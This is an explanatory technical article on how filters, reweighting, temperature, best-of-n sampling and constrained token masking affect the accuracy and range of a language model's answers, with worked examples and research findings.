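# How filtering and steering change the accuracy and range of a language model's answers

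## How a model chooses among answers, and how accuracy and range are measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Each prediction gives a probability for each possible piece, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The companies that develop models, and the operators who build products on them, can shift the probabilities, for instance to get more claims that someone can verify or only claims from peer-reviewed journals. One method is a *filter*, which accepts or rejects a whole answer or a single claim. Another is *reweighting*, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely without forbidding any. Both are forms of *steering*.

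Steering of this kind can remove errors, but it can also remove correct answers that don't fit the rule. Either way, the answers become more alike, so their similarity alone doesn't show whether the steering removed errors or correct answers.

### From tokens to whole answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a signal that the answer is over. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

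$$P(\text{answer}) = P(x_1)\times P(x_2\mid x_1)\times P(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\times\cdots$$

where each $x$ is a token and every term also depends on the question. No list of answers sits anywhere inside the program, yet the model fixes a probability for every answer it could write. These probabilities, as they stand before the steering under discussion, are the *base distribution*. The term is relative. For an operator who adds an instruction to the prompt, the base distribution already includes everything the developer's training did. For the developer planning another round of training, it is whatever the last round left behind.

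*LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses "Name one Spanish-speaking country" as an example of a question with many correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Mexico a probability of 0.7 and Spain, Colombia and Argentina 0.1 each. A program that always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) will answer Mexico every time, while one that samples will answer Mexico about seven times in ten.

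The *temperature* setting moves a program between these behaviours. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. If each country were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would raise Mexico's probability from 0.7 to 0.94, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 0.47. At $T=1$ the program uses the model's own distribution, and as $T$ approaches 0 sampling becomes greedy decoding, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. Low temperatures therefore produce *sharpening*, which moves probability toward the tokens that were already most likely. Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidate tokens. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) says that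 temperature changes how widely the program explores the distribution without changing the model's knowledge.

Programs often cut off the least likely tokens as well. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and min-p keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's probability. These cuts protect against nonsense, because a model's estimates are least reliable for rare tokens. They are also small filters, and can remove good answers. With top-p at 0.85, the program in the example would keep Mexico and two of the other countries, but could never give the fourth, which is also a good answer.

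Post-training and retrieval also shape the distribution before any token is drawn. *Post-training* is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Developers typically show the model curated examples of good answers, then train it on pairs of better and worse answers or on rewards for answers that pass a check. *Retrieval* means finding documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. In a typical setup, Wright, Masud and colleagues (*What and Whose Knowledge?*, 2025) took the top 20 search results for a topic, picked out the paragraphs closest in meaning to the question, and gave the model up to 1,000 tokens of them.

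### Where steering can act

Someone can bias a language model's answers at seven places between the first training run and the text on a user's screen. An ordinary request such as "answer only from peer-reviewed research" could take effect at any of them.

| Place | How the request could work there |
|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes or plays down text from outside journals before the model learns from it. |
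| Post-training | The developer rewards answers that rest on peer-reviewed work. |
| Prompt | An operator or user writes the request into the model's input. |
| Retrieved sources | The search tool returns journal articles and nothing else. |
| Internal activations | While the model computes, the program adjusts its intermediate values in a direction linked to scholarly answers. |
| Token choice | The program blocks or penalises tokens as the model writes, for example those that would begin a citation missing from an approved list. |
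| Check on the finished text | A second program looks up each reference and rejects the answer, or deletes the claims that fail. |

A user who types the request probably won't know which of these has happened, and each gives a different guarantee. An instruction in the prompt only makes compliance more likely. Restricting the search tool determines which documents the model reads, but the model can still write something it learned in training. A check at the end can strictly enforce a rule that a program can test, but it leaves no answer to return if every draft fails. In all seven versions, publication in a journal is a *proxy* for truth, meaning a property that someone can check, used in place of the one they care about.

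Some developers no longer let operators adjust token choice, which used to be their easiest control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has deprecated the settings for temperature, top-k and top-p. According to its reference for programmers, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature except the default of 1.0. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes a similar error from a small version of GPT-5. Control over sources, by contrast, has expanded. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced that an organisation's administrators could set lists of allowed or blocked web domains for the pages a model fetches. An operator who wants narrower answers today is more likely to get them through prompts and source lists than through temperature.

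### Four ways to score the answers

*Accuracy* is the share of a system's answers that are true or, for long answers, the share of claims that are true. The *answer rate* is the share of questions that the system answers. A system can raise its accuracy by answering fewer questions. Suppose that one system answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right, and that a stricter version answers 60 and gets 57 right. The stricter version has an accuracy of 95% instead of 80%, but it gives 57 correct answers instead of 80. Which version is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and these figures don't measure that.

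Published benchmark scores often combine how often a model answers with how often its answers are right, because graders tend to count a missing answer as wrong. This can hide why a score falls. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) ran thirteen openly available models on school mathematics problems and a harder multiple-choice test, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On the multiple-choice test, six models lost between 17 and 38 points from the lowest temperature to the highest, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points mostly because they answered less often. Their share of outputs that reached the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while their share of wrong answers did not rise. For three of the six, the answers given at 1.3 were about as accurate as those from greedy decoding on the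 same questions; for the other three, they were less accurate.

In the same experiment, cutting off rare tokens had no measurable effect on the stable models' accuracy at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, which fall within vendors' usual default range of 0.6 to 1.0. At 1.3, every such cutoff helped the fragile models. La Rosa used only 50 questions per test, so the experiment could have missed gains of up to about nine points in the stable group. Post-training also mattered, since two models built on the same base lost 19 and 38 points.

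*Answer coverage* is the share of the valid answers to a question that appear when someone asks the model many times. If about twenty countries count as Spanish-speaking, the model in the example covers a fifth of them, with perfect accuracy. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found the same combination in real systems. Across 100 requests to write about a famous physicist, they named roughly 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list. Measuring coverage requires a list of valid answers, and the list is usually an approximation. Wikipedia's, for example, leaves people out. Proofs that there are infinitely many primes can be worded in endless ways, so Kirsten and colleagues counted types of proof instead.

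*Claim recall* is the share of a long answer's true claims that remain after filtering. For example, a reply might make 20 claims, 16 of them true. If a filter deletes the four false claims and six of the true ones, accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, and claim recall is 10 out of 16, or about 63%. A filter that deleted everything except one safe sentence would also reach 100% accuracy.

### Measuring range

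Coverage counts an answer that appears once in a thousand tries as fully as one that appears every other time. To take the shares into account, researchers use entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the shares even out. Its scale is logarithmic, though, and hard to read. The exponential, $e^H$, is the *effective number of answers*: how many equally likely answers would be as varied as the set observed. Four equally likely countries give exactly 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 brings that down to about 1.3, although all four countries can still appear. Ecologists use the same quantity to compare the variety of species in different habitats. Wright and colleagues chose it for claims because ratios make sense on it, so that a model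 that scores 40 is twice as varied as one that scores 20.

Measuring range requires first deciding which answers are the same. Wright and colleagues had one model split every response into separate claims, and then grouped two claims together when each implied the other. A varied source keeps producing rare claims long after a narrow one has stopped producing new ones, so comparing equal numbers of samples can understate the difference in their range. To correct for this, they estimated how complete each sample was from the number of claims that appeared only once or twice, and trimmed the samples to the same level of completeness before comparing them.

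Where a program can check answers, as with computer code or mathematics, a common measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If each independent sample succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k ,$$

as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) states it. At 5% per sample, 20 samples give 64%. Chen and colleagues introduced the measure in their paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. In practice, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, evaluators draw a larger number $n$ of samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would include a correct one:

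$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Averaged over questions, pass@k reflects range because it depends on how a model's chances of success are spread across them. Suppose two models are both right 5% of the time on a single try. The first has a 5% chance on every question and reaches 64% with 20 tries. The second has a 10% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest, and reaches only 44%. Steering that makes a model more reliable on questions it could already answer, while eliminating its rare successes on others, will raise pass@1 and can lower pass@20. However, pass@k gives no credit for a second correct answer that differs from the first, and it counts a question as solved even if nobody can tell which sample is correct.

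Embedding-based measures turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and then score how spread out the answers are. The Vendi score is the best known of those that resemble an effective number. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines it as the exponential of an entropy computed from the similarities between answers. Identical answers score 1, and $n$ completely dissimilar answers score $n$.

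These scores are convenient because they need no list of valid answers, but they do not all respond to the same features. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 of them on collections of 10,000 items, varying one feature at a time: the number of groups, how evenly the items were spread across the groups, and how far apart the groups were. The most popular score, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives on all three, so a fall in that score alone is weak evidence of what exactly has narrowed.

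### Which differences count

Two answers can differ in *wording* alone, and the usual measures of this count the words or phrases they do not share. Answers can also differ in *meaning*, which embeddings are used to estimate. Wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less so. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that one post-trained model's stories used more varied phrases than its base model's but were much closer to one another in meaning.

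Variety of *valid answers* is a narrower idea, because what counts as valid depends on the request. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types on this basis. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so the answer should not vary. "How many positive whole-number divisors does 196 have?" also has one right answer, but there are several ways to reach it, and variety in the method can be useful. A question about why Isaac Newton is famous can be answered with different facts, and one about a good Mother's Day gift can be answered with different opinions.

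That last case involves variety of *viewpoints*, meaning the people, communities or positions that the answers represent. A system can balance viewpoints and still omit many valid answers. In an example from Kirsten and colleagues, three groups each hold several pieces of knowledge, and a system that always passes on the same one piece from each group is perfectly balanced but leaves out most of what the groups have to offer. A statistical measure of spread can't replace examining the viewpoints themselves, because a model's answers could stay widely spread after a whole position had dropped out. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own measures.

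The general measures of spread count wrong answers as well as right ones, so errors can be mistaken for richness. Suppose that the model, asked for a Spanish-speaking country, says Mexico 40% of the time and gives six other answers 10% each: three right (Spain, Colombia and Argentina) and three wrong (Brazil, Portugal and Haiti). A filter that removes the wrong answers lowers the effective number of answers from about 5.7 to about 3.2. Yet every valid answer is still there and is more likely than before, and accuracy has risen from 70% to 100%. Wrong answers can be useful to someone studying how a model fails, but they don't add to the range of knowledge it offers.

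Karouzos and colleagues use tasks with checkable answers to measure the spread twice, once over all the answers and once over the correct ones. If post-training reduces only the first figure, the lost variety consisted of errors; if it reduces both, the model's correct answers have also become less varied. They found that the share of lost variety that came from errors differed greatly from task to task, so a single figure for lost diversity is little help in judging whether the loss matters.

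### The range on show and the range in reserve

Most people ask a question once. Kirsten and colleagues use *accessible* diversity to mean the variety of answers that appears in such ordinary use, including across many people asking the same question. They use *latent* diversity to mean the variety that deliberate probing can recover. They estimated latent diversity by repeatedly asking for a new answer, each time ruling out the answers already given. They also tried asking for several answers at once and asking for alternatives in follow-up messages, which are both closer to what a real user might type.

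When asked to write about a well-known member of some profession, the models produced on average between 1.9 and 4 different valid names in ten ordinary attempts. All three ways of asking for alternatives produced more, but raising the temperature did not widen coverage substantially. Asking for alternatives can therefore help diagnose why a system gives a narrow range of answers. Answers that appear on request are still in the model, and a better prompt or interface may bring them out. If no request recovers an answer, the model may not have learned it, or the method of asking may be unable to reach it. Asking for alternatives also lowers accuracy. For one of the models, Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names it produced under repeated requests were invalid, so counting new names without checking their validity would have greatly overstated its range.

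### Distance from the base distribution

The measures so far describe one set of answers at a time, while *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions, typically the steered one and the base. To compute it, one draws answers from the first distribution, divides each answer's probability under the first by its probability under the second, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

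The divergence changes if the two distributions are swapped. Suppose that steering makes the answer "Argentina" impossible. The divergence is finite when we start from the steered distribution, because every answer that can still appear was also possible before steering. It is infinite when we start from the base distribution, because the base model sometimes answers "Argentina" and the steered model never does. A training method that penalises the first divergence therefore allows an answer to be lost completely, while one that penalises the second does not.

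The measured distance between the two distributions does not depend on which answers are correct, whichever direction it is calculated in. For example, removing a wrong answer that had 10% of the probability, and dividing that 10% among the other answers in proportion to their probabilities, moves the distribution exactly as far as removing a correct answer that had 10%.

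## Removing answers and reweighting them

The simplest way to steer a model is to let it answer as usual and discard the answers that break a rule. One formula gives the resulting distribution of answers. That distribution is also a standard for judging the practical methods, several of which only approximate it.

Suppose that a model gives five different answers to some question, and that an operator accepts only answers with support in a peer-reviewed journal.

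| Answer | True? | Published support? | Base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.40 |
| B | yes | yes | 0.10 |
| C | yes | no | 0.15 |
| D | no | no | 0.25 |
| E | no | yes | 0.10 |

Answers A, B and C are true, so the model is right 65% of the time. The operator's rule allows A, B and E. It blocks D, which is false, but also C, which is true but unpublished. E is false but gets through because journals sometimes publish false findings.

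### The exact filter

Write $p(y)$ for the base probability of an answer $y$, and let $a(y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The filtered distribution is

$$p'(y)=\frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p(y)\,a(y).$$

This is the conditional probability of each answer, given that it passed. Dividing by the acceptance rate $Z$, here 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.60, makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. A rises to 67%, and B and E rise to 17% each.

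Filtering multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, $1/Z$, which is about 1.67 here, so the accepted answers keep their relative odds. A is four times as likely as B both before and after filtering. A gains 27 percentage points and B gains 7 because A started higher. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that one idealised kind of training produces the same proportional gains if it can reward every correct answer. Real training rewards only the answers that appear in a sample, so common answers gain more often than rare ones and the odds shift.

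A filter also cannot add new answers, so an answer with zero probability in the base model still has zero probability after filtering. But removing common answers makes rare ones more frequent, so a user may see an answer for the first time. In ten tries, the base model has a 65% chance of producing B at least once, and the filtered model has an 84% chance.

Accuracy rises from 65% to 83%, because true answers make up 0.50 of the 0.60 probability that passes. A filter raises accuracy only if true answers pass more often than false ones. Here 77% of the probability on true answers passes, compared with 29% for false ones. If the two rates were equal, the filter would narrow the range of answers without changing accuracy.

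Filtering also loses C, and no number of further tries will recover it. The overall error rate halves, but E, the false answer supported by a journal, is the only error left and rises from 10% to 17%.

The operator's filter lowers the effective number of answers from 4.3 to 2.4. A perfect filter, which would accept only A, B and C, would lower it to 2.5, with 100% accuracy and no valid answer lost. Among the true answers alone, the effective number stays at 2.5 under the perfect filter and falls to 1.6 under the operator's.

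### Why this is the smallest change

Many distributions contain only accepted answers. A system that always answered A would satisfy the operator too. The exact filter is the one closest to the base distribution in KL divergence, and the proof takes one line. For any accepted answer, $p(y)=Z\,p'(y)$. Putting this into the definition of the divergence gives, for any distribution $q$ that contains only accepted answers,

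$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p')-\ln Z .$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ is the exact filter. The smallest possible distance is therefore $-\ln Z$, which is 0.51 in the example. Always answering A would move the distribution by 0.92. The extra 0.41 is a loss of range that the rule didn't require.

This way of setting up the problem comes from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020). The method sets requirements for the outputs, then chooses the distribution closest to the original model among all those that meet them. The requirements can apply to each answer, as a filter does, or to the whole collection. In one example, every text must be about sport and half of the texts must mention a female character. No rule for accepting or rejecting single texts can express the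 second requirement, because each text is acceptable whether or not it mentions a female character.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the exact filter as the ideal target for training models to prove theorems. They argue that staying closest to the base model preserves all the diversity it contained. This is fair in their setting, where a proof checker decides what passes, so the rejected answers are failed proofs. It doesn't carry over to the operator with the journal rule, because the formula preserves the odds among accepted answers but doesn't preserve C.

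### Sharpening on top of a filter

Systems often filter and sharpen at once, for example by checking answers sampled at a low temperature. Squaring the accepted answers' probabilities and rescaling them raises A to 89% and lowers B and E to 6% each. Accuracy rises again, to 94%, and the effective number of answers drops to 1.5. A temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect as squaring and rescaling if each answer were a single token.

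The odds of A to B are now 16 to 1. B is true and passes the check, and the filter had made it easier to find. But the sharpening reduced its chance of appearing in ten tries to 44%, which is lower than before any steering.

The extra accuracy also depends on the most common accepted answer being true. If A and E swap base probabilities, the false published answer becomes the common one. The filter alone then gives an accuracy of 33%, and squaring the probabilities reduces it to 11%. Filtering relies on the check to separate true answers from false ones, whereas sharpening relies on the model's ranking.

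### Soft reweighting

Instead of forbidding rejected answers, a developer can make them less likely:

$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{a(y)/\beta}}{Z(\beta)},\qquad Z(\beta)=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{a(y)/\beta}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how gentle the steering is. Steering multiplies the probability of each accepted answer, relative to a rejected one, by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ that factor is about 2.7, and accuracy in the example is 74%. C still has a probability of 7%, and D has 12%.

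| | Base | Exact filter | Filter, then squaring | Soft, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 40% | 67% | 89% | 54% |
| B (true) | 10% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| C (true) | 15% | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| D (false) | 25% | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| E (false) | 10% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 83% | 94% | 74% |
| Odds of A to B | 4:1 | 4:1 | 16:1 | 4:1 |
| Effective number, all answers | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
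| Effective number, true answers | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| KL divergence from the base | 0 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

As $\beta$ grows, the factor approaches 1 and the distribution returns to the base; at $\beta=10$ accuracy is 66%. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the distribution approaches the exact filter as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. At $\beta=0.2$ accuracy is already 83%, and C appears less than once in 500 answers. The first gains in accuracy need only a small change from the base. At $\beta=1$, the soft version achieves half of the filter's gain in accuracy while moving less than a fifth as far from the base.

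Soft reweighting also changes the base distribution as little as possible, but to meet a looser requirement. At $\beta=1$, about 80% of the answers have published support, and by Khalifa and colleagues' theorem no other distribution with that share is closer to the base. An operator who can accept one unsupported answer in five therefore doesn't need to remove C entirely.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) connects this formula to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a developer trains a model by rewarding some answers over others. Developers commonly train a model to maximise its average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the base. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible result is the distribution above, with the reward in place of $a(y)$. They interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the base distribution as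 the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

On their reading, choosing a target distribution and producing answers from it are separate jobs, and either can fail without the other. The loss of C and the survival of E are faults in the target, so a perfect implementation of the journal rule would reproduce them. Other faults arise when a system fails to match a sound target.

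Whether soft steering keeps the odds among good answers depends partly on whether the score is a plain yes or no. Suppose a grader gives A a score of 1.0 and B 0.9. At $\beta=1$ the odds of A to B move only from 4:1 to about 4.4:1, but at $\beta=0.05$ they reach 30:1, and B's probability approaches zero as $\beta$ shrinks further. A valid answer can therefore be removed by a small difference in score, which perhaps reflects only the grader's taste in wording.

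It also matters whether any penalty remains. With a yes-or-no score and a very small $\beta$, the target is still the exact filter. If the penalty is removed entirely, always answering A earns as much reward as the filter does, so the objective no longer favors keeping B.

### Drawing until an answer passes

Knowing the target isn't enough to produce answers from it, because the formula applies to whole answers and a model writes one token at a time.

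*Rejection sampling* gets round this by brute force. The program draws a complete answer, checks it, returns it if it passes and otherwise draws again. On each draw the chance of returning a particular accepted answer is $p(y)$, and the chance of having to start again is $1-Z$. Adding up the chances over all rounds gives

$$p(y)\left[1+(1-Z)+(1-Z)^2+\cdots\right]=\frac{p(y)}{Z},$$

which is the exact filter. The program needs no access to the model's probabilities and never has to calculate $Z$, so an operator who can only send questions and read replies can still use it.

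Getting an answer that passes takes $1/Z$ draws on average, which is 1.7 in the example but 100 if only one answer in a hundred passes. A real system has to limit the number of draws. The chance that none of $n$ draws passes is $(1-Z)^n$. With $Z=0.6$, all five of five draws fail about 1% of the time. With $Z=0.01$, all of a hundred draws fail 37% of the time, and reducing that to 1% takes 459 draws.

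A limit on draws doesn't distort the answers to any one question, provided the system gives no answer when it reaches the limit. But questions with a low acceptance rate will go unanswered more often.

### Best of n

In *best-of-n* sampling, the program always draws $n$ answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. With a yes-or-no score and ties broken at random, this behaves like rejection sampling with a limit on the number of draws, except that it returns an answer even when every draw fails. With three draws, the example system returns an answer that passes the filter 94% of the time. In the other 6% of cases it returns C or D, which leaves its overall accuracy at 80%.

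A graded score changes the outcome much more. Suppose the scorer ranks A just above B and E, perhaps because A has more citations. Best-of-3 then returns A 78% of the time, and best-of-10 returns it more than 99% of the time. With best-of-10, B's share falls from 10% in the base distribution to about 0.3%. Extra draws would bring rejection sampling closer to the exact filter, but here they remove a valid answer almost completely.

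How far can best-of-n move the distribution? If no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the base is

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

whatever the score measures. To see why, replace each answer's score by its rank $v$ among the model's possible answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The ranks of single draws spread evenly over that range, and the best of $n$ has density $nv^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives the formula. It comes to 0.64 for four draws, 1.4 for ten and 3.6 for a hundred, so the shift grows slowly.

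When answers tie or repeat, the formula gives only an upper limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves tighter bounds that use the probabilities of the individual answers. With the yes-or-no journal check, the formula's limit is 3.6 for a hundred answers, but the actual divergence can't exceed 0.51 however many answers the program draws.

### Masking tokens

Both of these methods waste whole answers. *Token masking* avoids this by applying the rule while the model writes. At each step, a program finds the tokens that could still lead to an acceptable answer, sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws the next token from them. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) does this with a parser, a program that tracks the text's structure as it grows.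 Masking requires the probability of every token at every step, so whoever runs the model has to apply the mask or give users a way to apply it.

Masking suits rules that a program can check on a half-written answer. These are usually formal grammars, such as the syntax of a programming language or of JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. A list of approved references would also work. Masking would not work for truth, because a program generally can't tell from the first few words of a sentence whether it will turn out to be true. When masking does apply, any answer the model finishes is certain to obey the rule. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that the model may not finish, for instance if it keeps opening brackets that it never closes.

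Masking usually produces a different distribution from the exact filter, though it looks like a faster way to apply the same filter. Suppose an answer opens with X with probability 0.9 or Y with probability 0.1. Only 10% of the completions of X are acceptable, while every completion of Y is. Acceptable answers that open with X therefore have a base probability of 0.09, and those that open with Y have 0.10. Under the exact filter, the probability of opening with X is 0.09/0.19, or 47%.

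A masking program allows both openings because each can still lead to a valid answer, so the model picks X 90% of the time. The program then restricts the model to the few valid completions of X. Every valid answer remains possible, but those that open with X become almost twice as common as they should be, and those that open with Y fall from 53% to 10%.

The correct probability of a token depends on what can follow it:

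$$p'(\text{token})\;\propto\;p(\text{token})\times\Pr(\text{acceptable ending}\mid\text{token}).$$

For X and Y, this gives 0.9 × 0.1 against 0.1 × 1, which restores the right odds. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the last factor *expected future grammaticality*. Masking in effect replaces this factor with 1 for every token that can still lead to a grammatical answer, however unlikely that is. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking is exact at a given step only if the factor is the same for every allowed token.

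Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small grammar that accepts only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings that start with 1. They asked Mixtral, an openly available model, for a binary string that ends in 1. About 90% of its strings ended in 1 without the grammar, but only 30% did with masking. The model was about as likely to start with 0 as with 1, and once it had started with 0, the mask forced it to finish 00000, which fits the grammar but doesn't end in 1.

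Nie and colleagues measured the gap between masking and exact filtering for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on small JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid outputs. They used total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common, and it is 0.43 in the example of X and Y. The distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 on the JSON formats and 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets, which the model rarely completed correctly without constraints. These are small artificial languages, chosen because a program can list every valid output, so the results show that large distortions are possible but not how common they are in everyday use.

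The same study covers speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them to save time. This method is normally guaranteed to preserve the large model's distribution. With a mask in place, it is guaranteed only to preserve the masked distribution, including any distortion from the mask.

### Repairing the distortion

An exact repair requires knowing, for each candidate token, the probability that the model will finish with an acceptable answer after choosing it. Nie and colleagues prove that, for grammars in general, computing this probability is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a hard combinatorial problem. Practical repairs either estimate this probability or use methods that don't require it.

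Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and is adjusted using its own earlier answers. After each answer, it records how much probability the mask removed along the way and lowers its estimates for the tokens that led there. With enough samples, the estimates become exact. In tests with the model Mistral-7B, after 2,000 samples per problem, ASAp was closer to the target than masking on two types of programming task, but it had hardly improved on some problems.

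Getting closer to the target also didn't always produce more correct programs. On one problem ASAp gave 1,588 correct answers out of 2,000 and masking gave 12, but on another ASAp gave 69 and masking gave 363. In the second case both methods were still far from the target, and the distortion from masking happened to favour the most likely outcome. Even a perfect repair only restores the base model's relative probabilities among valid answers, which helps accuracy if the model gives correct answers higher probability.

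Other methods work with several candidates. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method starts from a valid answer and repeatedly proposes a replacement, which it accepts or rejects by a rule that leads towards the right distribution. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) builds many partial answers in parallel, dropping the unpromising ones and copying the others. Both approach the exact filter as computation increases. Parys and colleagues object that neither gives the user a principled way to know when to stop.

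The paper's own method, CARS, uses rejection sampling but rules out invalid answers as it goes. The program draws an answer from the model without a mask. At each position in that answer, it finds every token that would have broken the rule, then removes from later draws the probability of any answer that has the same text up to that point followed by one of those tokens. Since this removes only invalid answers, the odds among valid answers never change, and the first accepted answer is already an exact sample. In a toy grammar for sums, one failed draw lets CARS remove more than 60% of the probability, compared with 9% for an older method that removes only the failed answer.

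Parys and colleagues tested whether exactness matters on 1,034 questions that a model has to translate into database queries. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, masking produced a query with the right result 52.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for CARS and 57.6% for plain rejection sampling. The gap of about five points is several times the variation between runs. Because every method used the same model and grammar, the gap is good evidence that the distortion can reduce accuracy. CARS needed 1.11 draws per question and plain rejection 2.06, so on this task exact filtering with CARS took hardly more computation than masking.

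For tasks that need many different outputs, the benefit was a wider range. In one experiment, the model wrote files in XML, another structured text format, as starting material for a tool that tests software by feeding it varied inputs. The tool ran about 7,985 lines of the target program with files from CARS, compared with 7,115 with files from masking.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimate the missing factor in advance. They let the model write 1,000 unrestricted answers for a given grammar and record, at every token, the parser's state and whether the finished answer was valid. A small statistical model then learns to predict from the parser's state and the next token how likely the answer is to be valid. During generation, the program multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. The mask stays in place, so the output still obeys the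 grammar.

On 14 grammars for short logical expressions, the version with the simplest statistical model came closer to the target than masking on 12. The KL divergence fell by a factor of four to five on average, and each answer took about 2.5 seconds, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp, which the researchers limited to 100 samples, ended further from the target than masking on 11 of the 14. Results on database queries were less consistent, with only four tested and masking still the best method on one. The researchers measured speed and distance from the target but not whether the outputs were correct, so it is unclear whether the accuracy gain that Parys and colleagues found carries over to this faster method.

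### When almost nothing passes

All of these methods have difficulty when $Z$ is close to zero, and $Z$ falls quickly as answers get longer. If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims passes 36% of the time and one with 100 claims passes 0.6% of the time. This is a reason to filter long answers claim by claim instead of as a whole.

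A system in this position can abstain, which maintains its accuracy but means it answers fewer questions. It can keep sampling, though the average number of samples needed grows as $1/Z$. Or it can return a poor answer, as best-of-n does when every candidate has failed and as masking did when it forced Mixtral to write 00000.

Better algorithms postpone the problem but don't remove it. Parys and colleagues gave each method 2,000 attempts to produce 100 valid test files for a database program. Even with the grammar in the prompt, no exact method produced that many with the Qwen models they tried. CARS is least effective when an error becomes visible only late in an answer, such as when a rule requires a particular token in twentieth place, because each failure then rules out little more than one long string. The researchers suggest using approximate methods in such cases and accepting some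 distortion to get an answer.

A low acceptance rate also makes a filter's mistakes more serious. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right half of the time, 99% of the answers that pass are correct. If it is right once in a thousand tries, only 9% are. A system that keeps drawing until an answer passes will eventually return one in both cases, and the user can't tell from the check alone which case it was.

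## Verifiable, peer-reviewed and true are different properties

The journal rule in the five-answer example blocked a true answer and passed a false one because it tests whether an answer has been published, while the operator wants answers that are true. "Verified", "peer-reviewed" and "accurate" each describe a different set of claims, though people ask for them as if they were interchangeable.

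### What each word means

A claim is *true* if it matches the facts, whether or not anyone has checked.

A claim is *verifiable* if someone could carry out a procedure that would settle whether it is true. Whether a claim is verifiable therefore depends on who is checking and how much time and money they have. A verifiable claim can still be false. For example, "196 has ten divisors" is easy to check, but 196 has nine. A useful verifiability filter has to run the check and accept only the claims that pass.

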